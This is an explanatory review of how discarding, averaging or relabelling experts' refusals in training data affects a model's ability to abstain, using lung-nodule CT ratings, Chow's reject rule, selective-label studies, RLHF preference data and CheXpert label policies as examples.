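# Learning when to abstain from expert data that rarely records expert refusals

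## What is lost when experts' refusals are left out of the data?

Machine-learning models often learn from labels that experts supply. A radiologist marks whether a scan shows cancer, a content moderator marks whether a post breaks a rule, and a contractor marks which of two chatbot answers is better. Sometimes an expert refuses to label a case because they cannot or will not choose. The refusal may be recorded as "cannot tell", "unsure" or a skipped item, or not recorded at all. A model abstains when it withholds an answer or passes the case to a person. Developers want models to abstain at the right moments, but the labels used to train them come mostly from cases that someone was willing to judge. How much harm this does depends on what happened to the refusals and why the experts refused.

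### One nodule and its four ratings

LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of CT scans from about a thousand patients, is a common benchmark for software that assesses lung nodules, small lumps that may or may not be cancer. Up to four experienced chest radiologists rated each nodule of 3 mm or more on a five-point scale. *Highly accurate model for prediction of lung nodule malignancy with CT scans* reproduces the scale, which runs from 1, "Highly Unlikely for Cancer", to 5, "Highly Suspicious for Cancer", with 3 standing for "Indeterminate Likelihood". A 3 was the closest option to a refusal, but a radiologist could also choose it as a considered estimate of middling odds.

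Suppose three radiologists rate a nodule 4, and a fourth, who would rather not judge it, gives it a 3. That reluctance can be lost from the data at several points.

The form is the first place a refusal can be lost. If it had offered only "benign" and "malignant" (a forced choice), the fourth radiologist would have had to pick one, and the label would have looked the same in the file as a colleague's firm one. If the form allows a 3, someone can still delete it afterwards. Narayanan (2026), in *Evaluating Multi-Task Morphological Concept Learning for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Assessment*, treats each radiologist's rating as a separate example and removes all the 3s, so this nodule would enter the data as three "higher risk" examples.

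Averaging and voting have much the same effect, even when nobody deletes a rating. In *Uncertainty-driven training for three-dimensional calibrated lung nodule classification*, Tripodi, De Rosis and Rezaeiravesh (2026) average the ratings, call a nodule benign below 2.5 and malignant above 3.5, and discard the rest "to reduce label noise". Our nodule averages 3.75, so it is labelled malignant, and the label doesn't show the 3. In *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application*, a study of neck fractures on CT, Sung, Chang and colleagues (2026) had two radiologists mark each scan positive, negative or indeterminate, and brought in a third for a majority vote when the two differed. As a result, three individual "indeterminate" votes ended up under a definite label.

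Other pipelines convert hedged language into yes or no. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of chest X-rays that used CT reports as the reference, counted a finding as positive even if the report called it only "possible" or "not excludable".

The last place refusals can be lost is the test set. Sung and colleagues started with 337 scans and dropped nine: five on which three radiologists disagreed, three with an indeterminate diagnosis and one with motion artifacts. Their reported sensitivity of 90.3% and specificity of 91.9% cover only the remaining 328. Lung-nodule studies exclude a far larger share. *Diagnose Like a Radiologist* (2022) excludes the 612 of 2,557 LIDC-IDRI nodules (24%) whose median rating is exactly 3, "as previous studies did". *Relationship between pulmonary nodule malignancy and surrounding pleurae,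 airways and vessels* (2021) uses the mean rating instead and excludes 949 of 2,505 nodules (38%) as uncertain.

Much therefore depends on a pipeline's label policy, the rule it applies to uncertain cases. Pipelines commonly drop these cases, but *AutoRad-Lung* (2025) keeps nodules with an average rating between 2.5 and 3.5 as a third class, "unsure". The examples below apply four such policies to three invented sets of ratings.

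| Label policy | Ratings 3, 4, 4, 4 | Ratings 3, 3, 3, 4 | Ratings 1, 1, 5, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripodi and colleagues: mean, drop the middle | malignant | dropped | dropped |
| *Diagnose Like a Radiologist*: median, drop a 3 | malignant | dropped | dropped |
| *AutoRad-Lung*: mean, keep the middle as a class | malignant | unsure | unsure |
| Narayanan: separate ratings, delete every 3 | three higher-risk examples | one higher-risk example | two lower-risk, two higher-risk |

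In the middle column, three of the four radiologists declined to call the nodule, and Narayanan's policy keeps only the fourth's positive label. Narayanan warns readers not to take the deletion as a gain in clinical reliability, since indeterminate cases matter in practice. In the right-hand column nobody refused, but two radiologists were sure of one answer and two of the opposite one. Averaging makes this disagreement look the same as four refusals. Even the "unsure" class in *AutoRad-Lung* therefore mixes disagreement with refusal, and it still misses the single refusal in the left-hand column.

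### When a model should abstain

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes an abstaining model as a predictor paired with a rejector. For each input, the model outputs either the prediction or a special symbol meaning "no answer". The classic rule for choosing between them comes from C. K. Chow, whose 1957 and 1970 papers opened this line of research, according to Mao's *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025).

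Chow's rule takes two lines to derive. Charge 1 for a wrong answer, nothing for a right one, and *c* for abstaining. Let *p* be the probability of the most likely label, given the input. Answering with that label then costs 1 − *p* on average, and abstaining always costs *c*. Answering is at least as cheap when 1 − *p* ≤ *c*, that is, when

*p* ≥ 1 − *c*.

If the penalty for abstaining is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the model should answer only when it gives its top label a probability of at least 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) adds that the exact probability above that threshold doesn't matter, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. With two classes, the top probability is never below 0.5, so a model has no reason to abstain once the penalty for abstaining reaches half the penalty for an error.

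Chow's rule requires accurate probabilities for the cases the model will face, including borderline ones, but no recorded refusals. Labels from experts who were willing to answer may or may not be enough to estimate those probabilities.

Coverage is the share of cases an abstaining model answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) formally defines selective risk as the share of all cases that the model both answers and gets wrong, divided by coverage. Suppose a model would get three of ten scans wrong if it answered them all. With an abstention penalty of *c* = 0.2, it answers only the seven scans on which its top probability is at least 0.8, and gets one wrong. Coverage is 70%, and selective risk falls from 30% to 0.1/0.7, or about 14%. The total penalty falls from 3 to 1.6, counting 1 for the error and 0.2 for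 each of the three abstentions.

Varying the threshold traces a risk-coverage curve. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) does this for cervical screening, retaining the most confident predictions at each level of coverage and deferring the rest. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) points out that such a curve depends only on how well the confidence score ranks cases by their likelihood of being right. A model whose probabilities are systematically too high can therefore still do well on the curve if it ranks cases well. The same probabilities can lead to wrong decisions under Chow's rule, which compares the probability itself with a fixed threshold.

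Now suppose radiologists had rated the three withheld scans indeterminate, and a pipeline had removed them before testing. The same model would make one error in seven while answering on every remaining scan, and its developer might conclude that it hardly needs to abstain. Tripodi and colleagues plot their LIDC-IDRI risk-coverage curves using nodules that have already passed a filter of this kind.

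Deferral is abstention that passes the case to a named person or expert. Mao treats plain abstention as the special case with one expert and a constant cost. With real experts, the cost varies. If a radiologist takes the three withheld scans and misreads one, model and radiologist together make two errors in ten. If the radiologist cannot read them either, deferral produces no label, perhaps only a follow-up scan, and the designer cannot tell from a dataset without refusals how often that will happen.

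### Why experts decline, and what a model should copy

Experts refuse for at least four reasons, and a model has cause to copy only some of them.

An expert may refuse because the input is defective, for example because a patient moved during the scan or software garbled a page of text. A model that will receive the same damaged input should abstain too and ask for a better one. It can often learn to do so without expert help, because the damage is visible in the input. Some annotation schemes have a separate label for this reason. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), annotators judging a rhetorical device in research papers choose "unsure" if they cannot decide and "garbled" if the text is unreadable.

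Sometimes even a clear input lacks the evidence needed for a label. Benign and malignant nodules, for example, can look alike on a sharp CT image. Hendrickx and colleagues note that more training data will not help where the classes overlap in this way, since the features that would separate them are missing. If a model has the same evidence as an expert who refuses to label such a case, it should refuse too. A model that also receives last year's scan may reasonably answer where the radiologist would not. Conversely, a radiologist who knew the patient's history may have given a firm label that the image alone cannot support. A model that sees only the image then has reason to abstain.

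In other cases the facts are clear but the rule or standard does not settle what to do. A moderator may fully understand a post but find that the policy does not address it. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, give the example of two driving behaviours, one faster and one safer, where neither is better on every objective. They distinguish this inherent conflict from refusals caused by incomplete data or an ambiguous request, and argue that declining to choose is then rational and informative. A model should copy such a refusal by sending the case to whoever is responsible for the rule, because answering it would in effect be making policy.

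The fourth reason is that the case lies outside the expert's competence. When a general radiologist passes on an unusual brain scan, we learn more about the radiologist than about the scan, which a specialist may read easily. A model trained on specialists' labels need not copy that refusal. Its own limits lie with inputs too unlike anything in its training data, even those a human might find easy. Hendrickx and colleagues call abstention on such inputs novelty rejection.

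Records rarely distinguish between the reasons for a refusal. *UrduMMLU* (2026), a benchmark of exam-style questions in Urdu, let annotators mark an item "unsure / skip", and its example of when to use this option is a question garbled by text-recognition software. Its filtering counts list 243 items with such a mark, 1,611 on which annotators disagreed and 1,247 that they flagged. A review of ear-infection software, *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for the Clinical Assessment of Otitis Media*, describes a study that excluded 152 of 1,632 records for reasons ranging from bleeding and blurred focus to "indistinguishable disease". Nobody can now work out how many of the 152 were diagnostically uncertain. According to the review, developers may have good grounds for removing poor images or conditions the tool was never meant to cover, but removing uncertain cases within its intended scope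 may limit its use on difficult patients. That seems right, but developers can only make this distinction if someone recorded why each case was excluded.

Low confidence is different from refusal. A radiologist who feels 60% sure and writes "malignant" has still given a definite label. The training data keeps the label but not the doubt, so it can't be distinguished from a label given with certainty.

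In research on language models, "refusal" usually means declining a harmful request. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) separates such refusals, which are based on policy, safety or copyright, from abstention on questions that have no definite answer. In one of its examples, a user's dog has been prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the user asks how much to give without stating the dog's weight. The request is harmless but lacks the information needed for an answer. Other scenarios include subjective questions, which have no agreed standard, and questions about events after the model's training data ends, which a person may be able to answer even though the model cannot.

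### Preference training

Much of the human judgment that shapes language models arrives as comparisons. A model first learns to predict text, and usually to follow instructions from worked examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people then see two responses to the same prompt and indicate which is better. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each response a score *r* so that the difference in scores predicts the choice. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the usual formula, in which σ is the logistic function, a curve that turns any number into a probability:

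P(response 1 preferred) = σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 points gives about 0.88. The developers then adjust the language model so that its responses earn high scores. The standard reward model assigns a score to every response, including those in pairs that no annotator would have been willing to judge, because it has no output for "cannot tell".

Researchers began dropping refusals from this kind of data early. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which established the method for deep learning, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed annotators pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The annotators could prefer either clip, call the two equally good, or say they could not compare them. The researchers recorded ties as a 50/50 target and left out pairs marked incomparable. Drago and colleagues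 describe discarding such pairs as common practice since.

Other interfaces prevent or discourage annotators from abstaining in the first place. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, reproduces an early screen from the AI company Anthropic on which the annotator must choose one of two answers. The robotics study *Residual Reward Models* (2025) provided a key for "equal" but asked its five volunteers to avoid it, and displayed each clip's total reward as a reference for when they did not know which was better. The study reports that most labellers in comparisons of this kind preferred the clip with the lower total, so they did not simply follow the number. But if a volunteer had no preference and did follow it, the database records a preference the volunteer did not have.

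## What can a model learn about abstention from confident labels alone?

Confident labels are enough for Chow's rule if a model can learn the right probabilities from them. That depends on how the refused cases differ from the ones that stayed in the data.

### What training on kept cases estimates

Write *x* for the recorded input, such as a CT image, and *y* for its label. Let *r* equal 1 if a definite label reached the training data and 0 if it did not. Chow's rule calls for *p*(*y* | *x*), the chance of a label among all cases with that input. A model that sees only kept cases, however many, learns *p*(*y* | *x*, *r* = 1), the chance of that label among cases that somebody labelled and nobody deleted. Bayes' rule connects the two:

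*p*(*y* | *x*, *r* = 1) = *p*(*y* | *x*) × *p*(*r* = 1 | *x*, *y*) / *p*(*r* = 1 | *x*).

The fraction is the survival rate of cases with input *x* and label *y* divided by the survival rate of all cases with input *x*. If it equals 1 for every label, the two probabilities are equal. With two labels, the formula is simpler in terms of odds, the probability of "positive" divided by the probability of "negative". Selection multiplies these odds by the survival rate of positives divided by the survival rate of negatives.

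Suppose half of the nodules with a certain appearance are cancers. The radiologist can also see last year's scan, which the model never gets. The radiologist is willing to write "malignant" when a nodule has grown since then, but often gives no label when it has not. If 90% of the cancers and 30% of the benign nodules receive a correct label, 100 such nodules produce 45 malignant labels and 15 benign ones. The model learns that the probability of cancer is 0.75 when it is actually 0.5, and more data of the same kind will not correct the error.

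*Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) gives the conditions under which an analyst may ignore the process that made data go missing. For methods based on the likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the observed data, there are two. The first is that the data are "missing at random", which for labels means that, given the recorded inputs, the chance of a blank does not depend on what the label would have been. The second is that the parameters governing the blanks are distinct from those governing the data. When labels are missing at random, the fraction above equals 1 and refusal is ignorable for the learned probabilities. Otherwise, refusal is informative. The second condition determines whether the blanks themselves hold information about the classes.

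Refusal in the nodule example is informative because the old scan, which is missing from the file, affects both the diagnosis and the radiologist's willingness to give one. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes the general case, in which an analyst can adjust for factors that influenced both the decision and the outcome only if the file records them. An analyst also cannot tell from the kept labels which kind of refusal occurred, because that would require comparing them with the missing ones.

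### A unanimity filter, worked through

A filter on agreement can distort probabilities in the same way, even if every annotator answers. Suppose three annotators independently judge each case of some kind, and each says "positive" with probability 0.7. A model that predicts an annotator's answer should then give "positive" a probability of 0.7. But suppose the pipeline keeps only unanimous cases. All three annotators say "positive" with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and "negative" with probability 0.3³ = 0.027, so 37% of the cases remain, and the model learns a probability of 0.343/0.37 = 0.93.

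Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.1 for abstaining, which puts Chow's threshold at 0.9. The model would abstain if it gave its answer the correct probability of 0.7, but it gives 0.93, so it answers. A randomly chosen annotator will disagree with that answer 30% of the time, so the average penalty is 0.3, three times the penalty for abstaining.

Requiring three annotators to agree cubes the odds, so 7/3 becomes 12.7. A model that answers when its confidence is above 0.9 therefore answers whenever the true probability is above 0.675. If five annotators must agree, that threshold falls to about 0.61. A stricter agreement filter thus makes the model abstain less, even though it looks like better quality control.

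The table gives the same case under other treatments.

| Treatment of the labels | Cases kept | Learned probability of "positive" | Decision at a 0.9 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every vote | 100% | 0.700 | abstain |
| Lose 63% of cases for reasons that depend on *x* alone | 37% | 0.700 | abstain |
| Majority vote of three | 100% | 0.784 | abstain |
| Majority vote of nine | 100% | 0.901 | answer |
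| Keep only unanimous cases, three annotators | 37% | 0.927 | answer |

The unanimity filter and the refusals that depend on *x* alone remove equally many cases. Only the filter causes the probability to be overstated, because a "positive" vote is more likely than a "negative" vote to match the other two. Majority voting removes no cases but also overstates the probability, because it turns every 2–1 split into a plain label.

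In *How many labelers do you have?*, Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) analyze what happens when a classifier is trained on the majority vote of several annotators. The classifier is roughly calibrated to the chance that a majority is right. In their basic model, its scores are too large by a factor that grows like the square root of the number of annotators, so calibration worsens as annotators are added. They tested this on 108 photographs of two similar blue birds, with 39 labels each, and on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small images with about 50 labels each. Training on the separate votes gave better calibration and fewer errors on the birds and on the 441 CIFAR-10H images where agreement was at most 90%. The two methods hardly differed on the whole of CIFAR-10H, because annotators were unanimous on more than 80% of the images. Voting therefore does little harm where experts nearly always agree.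 Cheng and colleagues also find that majority labels are more robust when the assumed model of how annotators vote is wrong.

Recalibrating the model doesn't fix the problem if the held-out labels were produced the same way as the training labels. Temperature scaling, a common method, divides a model's scores by a single number, which developers choose so that stated confidence matches the held-out labels. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) shows that with voted labels this fits the model to the wrong target, and that the resulting error grows with disagreement among annotators. The 0.93 in the worked example would pass a calibration check on any test set built with the same unanimity filter.

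### Cases that every expert refuses

If experts refuse every case of some kind, *p*(*r* = 1 | *x*) is zero and the formula is undefined for those cases. The model still outputs a number for them by extrapolating.

Suppose experts label the cases at both ends of a scale and refuse everything in the middle, for reasons that depend on *x* alone. A logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the features through the logistic curve, is trained on those labels. If the true probability follows a logistic curve, and the labels at the ends include occasional exceptions, those labels determine the whole curve. The model will then give probabilities near 0.5 in the correct part of the gap and abstain there, although there are no labels from the gap to confirm that the curve has the assumed shape.

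The outcome is worse if the labelled cases are all negative on one side of the gap and all positive on the other. A steeper curve then always fits better, so the best fit approaches a step somewhere in the gap, and the model becomes nearly certain about almost every case that no expert would judge. Developers usually penalise steep curves, which keeps the slope finite, but the strength of the penalty then determines the model's confidence in the gap. If the refused region lies beyond one end of the labelled cases, the weighted sum typically grows with distance, so confidence can rise as cases get further from anything an expert has labelled.

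De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for selection often fail on such data even when no unobserved factor affects which cases get labeled. Reweighting, for example, multiplies each labeled case by the inverse of its chance of being labeled, so a kind of case that experts label one time in ten gets a weight of 10. If experts never label a kind of case, there are no examples of it to reweight. Novelty rejection may catch some of these inputs, but it can miss a borderline nodule, which looks intermediate between labeled nodules rather than unusual.

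### How blanks can reveal the boundary

Refused cases can improve a classifier if the pipeline keeps their inputs and leaves the labels blank. Ahfock and McLachlan (2019), in *An Apparent Paradox*, show that a classifier trained on a partly labelled sample can have a lower expected error than one trained on the same sample with every label filled in.

In a simple example, cases vary along a single measurement, with negatives mostly on the left and positives mostly on the right, and experts label the clear cases but leave blanks where the classes overlap. Labels there are almost random, so it takes many of them to locate the boundary, whereas a tight cluster of blanks marks it directly. Ahfock and McLachlan illustrate this pattern with flow cytometry data, measurements of cells that experts sorted by hand, in which most of the unsorted cells appear near class boundaries. *On missing label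 patterns in semi-supervised learning* (2019) also argues that expert labelling produces systematic blanks of this kind.

The mathematics uses Fisher information, a measure of how tightly data pin down a model's parameters. With γ for the expected share of blanks, the result is:

information in the partly labelled sample = information in the fully labelled sample − γ × information in the labels that are missing + information in the pattern of blanks.

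A partly labelled sample is more informative than a fully labelled one when the pattern of blanks adds more information than the missing labels remove. The derivation assumes that the two classes follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that the chance of a blank rises with the difficulty of the case along a logistic curve. Given the features, the chance of a blank does not depend on the class, so an analyst can ignore the pattern of blanks without introducing selection bias into the learned probabilities. But doing so wastes information, because the boundary between the classes also determines where the blanks fall, which violates Rubin's condition of distinct parameters.

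Ahfock and McLachlan measure the benefit by dividing the excess error of the fully labelled classifier by that of the partly labelled one. Excess error is the error above that of the best possible classifier. The ratio reaches 40.4 when the classes overlap heavily, blanks depend strongly on difficulty and 46% of labels are missing. It falls to 0.01 when blanks depend only weakly on difficulty and 99% of labels are missing. Simulations with 500 cases came close to the theory, giving 38.1 instead of 40.4. With 100 cases and too few blanks to estimate their pattern easily, one ratio was about 4 instead of the predicted 12.8.

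The fortyfold figure corresponds to a small change in total error. In that setting, even the best possible classifier is wrong on 31% of cases. With one measurement and 500 labelled cases, the paper's formula gives an excess error of about 0.09 percentage points above that. Using the blanks removes nearly all of this excess but does not reduce the 31%. Better parameter estimates should also improve the probabilities that Chow's rule uses, but the study did not test abstention, because it measured error with every case answered.

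*Informative missingness and its implications in semi-supervised learning* (2025) finds that the gain is largest when classes overlap moderately, few cases have labels, and whether a label is missing depends strongly on uncertainty or class. *Favourable Missingness in Semi-Supervised Classification for Exponential Mixture Models* (2026) extends the analysis beyond normal distributions. A sample missing equally many labels at random is a fairer comparison than a fully labelled one, and *Learning from Uncertainty-dependent Missing Labels for Semi-supervised Classification* (2026) gives the condition for beating it. Labels near the class boundary are the most informative about it, so when they are missing, the pattern of missing labels has to make up for that extra loss.

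The refusal rate also has to keep rising towards the boundary. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, 2016) studies an algorithm that chooses which cases to send to a labeller who sometimes errs and sometimes refuses. If refusals become steadily more frequent near the boundary, the algorithm can find it from the refusals alone. If the rate levels off, say at 60% throughout a band, the refusals show only that the boundary is somewhere in the band, and the algorithm also needs the error-prone labels. A pipeline that deletes refused cases, as many of the lung-nodule studies do, cannot use this information.

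### What a refused query is worth

Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (2026), in *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention*, ask which cases a developer with a limited budget should send to an expert who may refuse. Let *s*(*x*) be the chance that the expert answers case *x*. The information to expect from sending it is

*K*(*x*) = *s*(*x*) *J*(*x*) + *s*(*x*)(1 − *s*(*x*)) *q*(*x*) *q*(*x*)ᵀ.

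The term with *J*(*x*) is the information in the label, multiplied by the probability that the expert gives one. The other term is the information from seeing whether the expert answers. In it, *q*(*x*) measures how much the log-odds of an answer change when the parameters change slightly. The factor *s*(1 − *s*) is largest when the expert is equally likely to answer or abstain, and zero when the expert always or never answers, because the outcome is then already known.

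Part of that second term reflects the expert more than the classes. Some experts are reluctant in general, and some grow reluctant faster than others as cases get harder. The parameters for these traits are called nuisance parameters because the analyst has to estimate them but isn't interested in them. The method therefore splits *q* into a part for the classifier and a part for the expert's habits, then subtracts from the classifier's part whatever the habits could explain, leaving a residual as in a regression. Only this residual counts as information about the classifier. If the residual is zero, refusals add no such information, even though the refusal rate depends on the classifier's parameters.

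The result assumes that every label the expert gives is correct and that, given the features, whether the expert answers does not depend on the true class. The nodule example violates the second assumption, because the old scan made cancers more likely to get a label. The theory therefore shows what refusals can add when they cause no bias, but it does not address the biased case.

It also shows that when refusal depends on entropy, a measure of uncertainty that peaks at the boundary, the useful refusals come from the slopes on either side of that peak. Entropy is flat at the peak, so a small shift of the boundary barely changes the chance of refusal there, and a refusal exactly at the boundary contributes no direct information about the classifier. In a simulation with the boundary at 0.3 and refusals strongly driven by uncertainty, the response-aware rule scored queries near 1.2 highest.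 It got answers to about 40% of its queries, against only about 20% for rules that targeted the most uncertain cases.

Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan removed only the response term from the query scores to isolate the value of the refusals. Including the term cut excess error by about 23%, or about 0.011 percentage points, in the moderate-refusal setting at the largest budget. In the other settings with informative refusals, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

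They then replayed real refusals from ten annotators who had sorted 2,999 consumer complaints by product, each answering between about 75% and 97% of them. If an annotator had refused to label a complaint, the algorithm got no label. Otherwise, it got the benchmark category instead of the annotator's own choice, so labelling errors had no effect. All methods began with the same 300 queries.

After 150 further queries, entropy sampling, which asks about the most uncertain cases, had a test error of 24.6%, against 25.8% for the response-aware rule. After 600, the response-aware rule was slightly ahead, at 23.1% against 23.5%, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. At the two largest budgets, the response-aware rule did have a significant lead, after correction, over a rule that only discounts each query by the chance of an answer. That lead was about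 0.12 percentage points, or one complaint in a test set of 900, and only one of the ten annotators showed a significant gain individually. The two rules also differ in how they count information from earlier queries, so this small gain may not come from the refusal term. Human refusals can evidently carry information about a boundary, but it helped very little in this test.

### When a biopsy or follow-up supplies the label

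The discussion so far assumes that labels come from experts' judgments. If a label instead comes from a biopsy or a year of follow-up, it does not depend on whether a radiologist was willing to judge the nodule. A model can then estimate *p*(*y* | *x*) from outcomes, including those of nodules that every radiologist rated indeterminate, and apply Chow's rule without a record of the refusals. Training the model to abstain where radiologists refused could even do harm, because an image may contain a pattern that they cannot see but that predicts the biopsy result. The model would then withhold answers it could have got right.

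Zhu and Nowak (2022) give theoretical support for this argument in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention*. Their algorithm learns from labels alone when to abstain, and it is guaranteed to abstain only where the true label is close to a coin flip. However, their setting lets the algorithm request labels for hard cases and get them. Outcomes are often harder to obtain. If a moderation policy doesn't address a post, no later event will settle how to label it. Even in medicine, the outcome may exist for only one class. Cheng and colleagues cite a skin-lesion dataset in which biopsy confirmed the malignant cases while physicians' consensus determined the benign ones.

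A doctor's decision not to test a patient differs from an expert's refusal to label a case, but both leave the case without a label. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists studies of selective labels, where an earlier decision determines which cases get labeled, in diagnostic testing, child welfare, hiring, credit and content moderation.

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) shows how severe this problem can be in diagnosing acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Some forms show clearly on a recording of the heart's electrical activity, called an electrocardiogram (ECG), but others may leave it normal. Doctors need an invasive test, catheterisation, to confirm the diagnosis. A patient with a normal ECG usually gets that test only because something else worries the doctor, such as symptoms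 or a blood result that the model never sees. Among tested patients, a normal ECG therefore starts to look like a sign of disease.

At the testing rates in the simulation, a hidden form of the disease that affects one patient in ten, whatever the ECG shows, would appear in about 40% of tested patients with the most normal ECGs but only about 2% of untested patients with similar ECGs. Among tested patients with the most abnormal ECGs, the rate would stay at 10% because nearly everyone in that group gets tested. A model could therefore learn the probabilities for tested patients perfectly and still be wrong about untested patients.

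The researchers trained three ECG models on catheterised emergency patients to predict who would need a blocked artery reopened or bypassed. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the event above a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is guessing. Among tested patients, the models scored between 0.740 and 0.770. Among untested patients, they scored between 0.381 and 0.478 at predicting serious cardiac events within 30 days, which is worse than guessing. No confidence threshold can correct a reversed ranking, and a risk-coverage curve drawn from the tested patients would not reveal the reversal. In the simulation, reweighting by the model's inputs alone did not prevent the reversal, but reweighting by the true chance of being tested, which used information the model lacked, restored a useful ranking.

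The two scores measure different outcomes, since nobody knows which untested patients had blocked arteries, and a cardiac event can have other causes. But ECGs can predict cardiac events in untested patients. Models trained on specific kinds of heart attack, using a separate group who had all undergone the invasive test, scored between 0.680 and 0.709 at predicting these events. A model trained on unstable angina, which can occur without ECG changes, scored 0.310. The lack of ECG changes may not fully explain that low score, because a model trained on a type of heart attack that can also leave the ECG normal was among those that did well on untested patients.

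The same experiment also supports the optimistic view. The model trained on one outcome, fully blocked arteries, sorted untested patients into ten groups whose rates of serious events ranged from 2.7% to 30.5%. Doctors had ordered neither catheterisation nor a stress test for any of these patients. So outcome labels can replace records of refusal in deciding when a model should answer, provided either that the outcomes cover the patients it will face, or that the recorded inputs account for who was tested and every kind of patient had some chance of a test.

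Confident labels alone are not enough to decide where a withheld case should go. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) points out that research on deferral usually models the performance of the human who takes over, and biopsy results alone do not show how well a radiologist would read the withheld scans.

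## In medical imaging, what do models learn when uncertain cases are dropped, relabelled or kept?

Radiologists often record their doubts in reports and ratings, so researchers can train the same model on the same images under several label policies and compare the results. Most of these comparisons measure how well the model ranks or classifies cases that have a definite answer. Chow's rule depends on the model's probabilities for borderline cases, but few comparisons check them.

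### Five policies for chest X-rays

Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) released *CheXpert*, a dataset of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital. A program with hand-written rules extracted labels for 14 observations from the radiologists' reports. If the radiologist affirmed a finding anywhere in the report, the program labelled it positive. If the radiologist only hedged, for example with "may represent", the program labelled it uncertain. The program also used "uncertain" for ambiguous wording such as "heart size is stable", which leaves open whether the heart is enlarged, so an uncertain label doesn't always mean that the radiologist was unsure.

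For some findings, uncertain labels outnumber positive ones. Consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung, is uncertain in 12.78% of the training studies and positive in only 6.78%. For pneumonia the figures are 8.34% and 2.44%, while for fractures only 0.26% of labels are uncertain. The counts for every finding add up to the same 187,641 studies, so reports that never mention a finding must have been labelled negative for it.

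Irvin and colleagues trained networks under five policies and tested them on 200 studies. They focused on consolidation, atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), edema (fluid in the lungs) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The table gives AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Policy for uncertain labels | Atelectasis | Cardiomegaly | Consolidation | Edema | Pleural effusion |
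|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 0.818 | 0.828 | 0.938 | 0.934 | 0.928 |
| Map to negative | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.931 |
| Map to positive | 0.858 | 0.832 | 0.899 | 0.941 | 0.934 |
| Self-training: fill in the predictions of the "drop" model | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.939 | 0.935 | 0.932 |
| Keep as a third class | 0.821 | 0.854 | 0.937 | 0.928 | 0.936 |

The 95% confidence intervals are about 0.06 to 0.12 wide, and within each column they all overlap. Irvin and colleagues also compared the best and worst policy for each finding on the same patients, which is a more sensitive test. Only two differences were significant: mapping uncertain labels to positive beat mapping them to negative for atelectasis, and keeping them as a third class beat dropping them for cardiomegaly. The researchers used the same 200 studies to choose the best saved versions of each network, so all the scores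 are probably somewhat too high.

The way radiologists write plausibly explains the differences between findings. Radiologists who write "possible atelectasis" usually think it is there, so a positive label suits it. They also often write "atelectasis versus consolidation", and the program marked both as uncertain. When a panel of radiologists reviewed such images, they often settled on atelectasis and ruled out consolidation, which would explain why the all-positive policy did worst on consolidation. Many uncertain cardiomegaly cases were borderline, such as "minimal cardiac enlargement", so a model trained without them has few borderline examples to learn from.

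Dropping was also fairly mild here, because it removed only the label for one finding and the image still trained the network on the others. The lung-nodule studies drop the whole nodule from the data.

### Why the benchmark could not measure abstention

Three of the five policies have the same target probability. If 100 X-rays look alike to the model and 10 are labelled positive, 30 uncertain and 60 negative, dropping the uncertain cases leaves 10 positives among 70, so a model with enough data learns a probability of 14%. The third class leads to the same figure because Irvin and colleagues discarded the model's "uncertain" output at test time and rescaled the other two, which gives 0.10/(0.10 + 0.60), or 14%. Self-training fills in each of the 30 uncertain labels with 14%, so the target stays the same. If these three policies score differently, the cause must be what the network learns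 from limited data during training. Only mapping uncertain labels to negative (10%) or positive (40%) changes the target.

Now suppose the penalty for abstaining is a fifth of the penalty for an error, so the model should answer only when it gives an answer a probability of at least 80%. The all-positive model gives "negative" a probability of 60% and abstains. The other four models answer "negative". The right decision depends on how many of the 30 uncertain patients have the finding, a number that none of the five policies uses. If 15 do, the true probability of the finding is 25% and the model should abstain. If three do, it is 13% and the model should answer.

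Rescaling also hides the model's uncertainty from its users. An X-ray with probabilities of 15% positive, 80% uncertain and 5% negative gets a final score of 75%, the same as one with 75% positive, 0% uncertain and 25% negative.

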